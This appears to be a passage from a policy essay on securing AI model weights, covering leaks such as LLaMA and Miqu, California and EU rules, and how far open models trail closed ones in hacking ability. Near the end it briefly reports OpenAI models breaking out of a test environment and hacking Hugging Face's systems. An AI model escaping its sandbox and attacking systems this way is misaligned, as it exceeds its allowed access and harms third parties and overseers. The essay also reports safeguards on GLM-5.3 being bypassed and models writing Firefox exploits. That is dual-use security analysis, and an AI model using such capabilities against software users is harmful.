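To decide where each defence belongs, RAND's researchers asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of theft was for each grade of attacker. They generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which the attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it, and level 1 is roughly what an ordinary technology company already has.

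Level 3 is the closest fit, because its attackers include disgruntled employees and the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu apparently had the files already. RAND noted that most people who use a model's weights do not need to read out the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying, a defence it placed at level 3. A developer that makes a gated release like LLaMA's cannot do this, because it sends download links to thousands of outsiders, and by RAND's standard it gives up on weight security from the first day.

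Even excellent security protects a developer's lead only for a while. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a well-guarded model after two years would take only an eighth of the computing power. The paper also describes the know-how behind such gains as much harder to protect than weights, since researchers remember it and share it in conversation.

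### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have since made part of this a legal duty for the largest developers. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

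The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail, including a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches such as the theft of weights.

LLaMA would have fallen below both thresholds. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). For LLaMA's 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that gives about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/180 of California's threshold and 1/18 of Europe's.

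It is less clear how these laws would treat a large model leaked through a customer, as Miqu was. California's duty concerns unreleased weights, and a company could argue that it had released a model by giving copies to customers. The preamble to the EU's act mentions accidental leakage and unauthorised releases, which fits this case better, but a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles. A regulator who wanted to cover gated copies would do better to mention them explicitly.

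### Whether such duties favour large closed companies

Many supporters of open models think rules like these favor the companies that already dominate. Vipul Ved Prakash, one of the letter's critics, warned of "handing over the keys" of AI to a few companies that had shaped the debate. New America's *Responsible Use* quotes the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which calls for "openness, transparency, and broad access" as the way to reduce harm from AI.

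The strength of this argument depends on the duty. A rule that developers must protect the weights they keep private would not apply to weights they publish, and RAND's researchers wrote that there is no value in securing copies of a public model. Such a rule would still be easier for Google to afford than for a start-up, since much of the cost of good security is the same for companies of any size. California's revenue threshold is a sensible way to address that problem.

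If Meta were liable for harm from a copy of its weights that somebody posted against its wishes, it would be hard to explain why a company that posted its own weights should pay nothing. Courts or lawmakers would probably end up applying the same rule to open releases, and few small developers could take on that risk. The senators' licensing plan would also be hard on small developers if the licensing body set its threshold low, so the critics are right that these measures would favor large companies.

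Even the narrow duty could hurt academic researchers. A developer that must answer for every copy it hands out has good reason not to hand out any, and it can avoid that responsibility by hosting the model or publishing it. If it hosts its best models, researchers who need the weights have to rely on something like the sandbox the senators asked about.

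## What later evidence shows about security, harm and delay

Holding developers responsible for leaks makes sense only if developers can prevent leaks and the leaks do harm. In the summer of 2023 there was little evidence on either point. There is more now, along with measurements of how soon someone else openly releases a model as good as the one a company keeps private.

### Do weights stay secret when nobody hands out copies?

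LLaMA and Miqu are not the only well-known models to have leaked, and the copies got out in different ways:

| Model | Date of leak | How the copy escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Posted days before a planned open release |
| NovelAI's image generator | October 2022 | Stolen from the developer |
| LLaMA | March 2023 | Apparently from an approved recipient |
| Miqu | January 2024 | From a customer's employee |
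| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Posted a day before a planned open release |

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, Stable Diffusion reportedly appeared on 4chan before its release date. Neither that leak nor the Llama 3.1 leak is good evidence about how well developers can keep weights secret, because a developer about to publish its weights has little reason to guard them.

The NovelAI leak is evidence against the view that hosted access is safe. NovelAI sold AI-written stories and anime-style pictures by subscription and did not release its models. In October 2022 intruders got into its code repositories, and its image models were soon circulating by torrent. But NovelAI was a small start-up, so the break-in is weak evidence about the defences of a company like Google.

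As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a leak of a leading hosted model's weights. The closest case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company.

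Despite the headline, there is no report that the group got the weights. They could use Mythos, which is bad enough, but they could not post it on 4chan, and Anthropic could still cut them off. (Two weeks later, it reportedly hadn't.)

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. Wide access also made LLaMA's gated release likely to fail. The risk applies to logins as well as files, but a developer can cancel a login. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, which is a plausible guess.

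The absence of public leaks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers only limited reassurance. From LLaMA's leak to December 2026, the three companies together account for a little over 11 company-years. If each had a 20% chance of a public leak every year, the chance that all three would get through that period without one would be about 8%. At 10% a year, it would be about 31%. A very high rate therefore looks unlikely, but 10% a year is quite possible. At that rate, a company has a 65% chance of at least one leak within ten years. These estimates don't cover theft by spies, who would keep the file to themselves.

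Gated releases also present a selection problem, since people remember the ones that leaked. In May 2022 Meta offered OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, to approved researchers on much the same terms as LLaMA. AI Sweden, a national AI centre, gave its Nordic-language model GPT-SW3 to approved applicants before opening it to everyone. Neither model has a well-known leak.

These two cases show that a gated release can hold, but hobbyists had less reason to want either model than LLaMA. OPT-175B takes up 350 GB at two bytes per parameter, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, takes up 26 GB. If demand drives leaks, gated release works best for the models that the fewest people want.

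A full list of gated releases, with the number of recipients for each, would let researchers calculate a leak rate. For hosted models, the missing evidence concerns thefts that were never made public, and it would have to come from the companies. California's narrow reporting rule could leave most of those thefts secret.

### What people did with LLaMA

A few days after the LLaMA leak, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a way to test whether it was dangerous. They noted in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use except in a research study. If reports of malicious use were still "conspicuously absent" a few months later, they wrote, people should rethink the risk.

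They did not count students who cheated on homework, or the news site CNET, which published error-filled investment advice. The students and CNET wanted to save time or make money, and they did not need an open model to do it. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse to write misinformation, but that doesn't stop students from asking it for essays.

Their colleague Matt Salganik objected that malicious users try not to get caught. He pointed out that wildlife biologists adjust their counts for species that are hard to spot. One of the pair replied that software for detecting machine-written text works fairly well across many texts, even if it is unreliable on any single one.

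This is a weak reply. Such software might show that language models wrote a flood of public posts, but not which ones, and it doesn't help with private messages that nobody reports. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models for fraud and disinformation, and outsiders see very few of those conversations.

A lack of reported misuse should lower an estimate of harm more when misuse is more likely to become public. Suppose someone is initially 50% confident that LLaMA will cause serious misuse. If such misuse would become public 80% of the time, hearing of none should lower the estimate to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or 17%. If it would become public only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%. The test was therefore sound in principle, but it provides much stronger evidence about spam, which is easier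 to notice, than about careful fraud.

Some misuse came to light, but little of it clearly depended on the leak. The automated Tinder conversations in the senators' letter were a nuisance that people could also create with a hosted chatbot. In July 2023 the email-security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing phishing emails. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, so its makers did not need LLaMA.

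Reuters reported the most serious case in November 2024. Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work, which they described in a June 2024 paper. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but that evidently did not stop them. The case is good evidence that licences don't bind a foreign army. It is poor evidence about the LLaMA leak, because the researchers may have used Llama 2, which also came in a 13-billion-parameter version and had been free to download for almost a year by the time of the paper.

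These questions all concern marginal risk, so the answers depend on what difference a leak made. The Stable Diffusion leak made the model available only a few days early. 4chan users did real harm with the leaked copy by making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, but anyone could download the model within a week anyway.

The difference is longer for LLaMA. Christopher Manning considered the Emirati model Falcon better than LLaMA, and the research group Epoch AI lists Falcon's release date as 25 May 2023. By that measure, the leak gave the public a model of LLaMA's quality about twelve weeks early.

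The leak's benefits should be discounted in the same way. Alpaca, the best-known early research built on LLaMA, came from Stanford, and Meta's gated release was meant for academics, so the work would probably have happened without the leak. The hobbyists who got LLaMA running on laptops depended more on the leak, since few of them would have qualified for access, but they could have started on Falcon in May. However, if LeCun is right that demand for the leaked model helped persuade Meta to open Llama 2, the leak's indirect effects, good and bad, were much larger than the effects of having a model twelve weeks early.

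LLaMA's record is a poor guide to current models, which can do far more than it could. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, Falcon scores 104, the first version of GPT-4 scores 126, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 152. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument was that producing lies or spam was never the hard part of spreading them. Breaking into computers is different, because attackers often lack the skill to do it.

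In an October 2026 experiment, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the Firefox browser (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They gave it security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from these fixes and built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions they tried. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after roughly $100,000 spent on setup and preliminary tests. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed.

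It is harder to say whether such abilities have caused much damage yet. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible harm.

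A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", followed a few weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". A quiet month is the same kind of evidence as Narayanan and Kapoor's few months, but weaker, because an intruder can easily stay hidden for longer than a month. But Black October doesn't refute Lambert either, because a disclosed vulnerability is one that somebody, often a defender, found and reported.

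People who investigate attacks would provide better evidence if they routinely published which model the attacker had used. Researchers could then ask whether a hosted model would have refused to help, and whether an older open model would have worked just as well.

### How much time restriction buys

Even if a model's weights never leak, another developer may publish an equally good model. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

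To get this figure, its researchers took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. This standard is generous, and the gap rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

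Epoch AI says even this may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from a small number of simulated networks.

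In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported Epoch AI's own cybersecurity scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then.

| Measurement | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
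| AISI, hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures differ somewhat from the delay that restriction provides. A leak would end that delay, as one did for LLaMA after a week. Hosting a model may also shorten the gap, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Trump administration officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. If they are right, keeping a model entirely private would delay competitors longer than hosting it.

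The gap became a political question in July 2026, when 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models widen access, increase competition and let defenders use tools comparable to the attackers'. Meta and Mistral, the developers of LLaMA and Miqu, signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that more capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

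The signatories concede this. They wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that closed models are not safe either, since outsiders can breach or misuse them. The letter never mentions LLaMA or Miqu, and neither does Axios' summary of Amodei's argument. LLaMA would have been a good example for Amodei, because Meta tried to get it back and could not. It would have helped the signatories less, because neither developer had kept its leaked model on its own servers.

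Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls.

Axios also presents a July security breach as a live test of Amodei's argument, which is odd because the models involved were closed. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems. The aftermath gave more support to the letter's signatories. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself.

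The release of Mythos Preview shows how a developer can use a few months' lead over attackers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, along with $100 million in usage credits, according to Just Security. This was meant to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Mozilla alone used Mythos to find and patch 271 in Firefox.

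Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived within five months of the Mythos announcement. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Defenders with access to Mythos therefore still had a lead in June, when *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had closed the gap and made the restriction pointless. GLM-5.3 removed most of that lead about two months later.

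A delay of a few months can be enough to protect software because attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed, however good their models become. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so four months allows about 17 rounds of fixes. LLaMA's restrictions held for a week, but there was nothing comparable to patch in that time. A short delay also does little against harms that no update can fix, such as deepfakes or personalised fraud, unless people use the time to prepare other defences.

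Even for software, once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the fix, ship it and get it installed. The Firefox experiment shows that attackers can learn where to look from a published fix, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Hospitals and other organisations that update slowly have a harder problem. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observed that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, cannot change tactics in a week.

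Restriction also hurts defenders who aren't given access. Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers were getting nearly equivalent open models while defenders were denied Mythos. Glasswing's partners maintain software that many other people use, so its fixes reach far beyond the 51 organisations, but they wouldn't cover a hospital's own custom systems.

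Anthropic's total is the number of flaws found. To judge whether the delay was worthwhile, one would need to know how many of those flaws had fixes installed on people's machines when GLM-5.3's weights came out.
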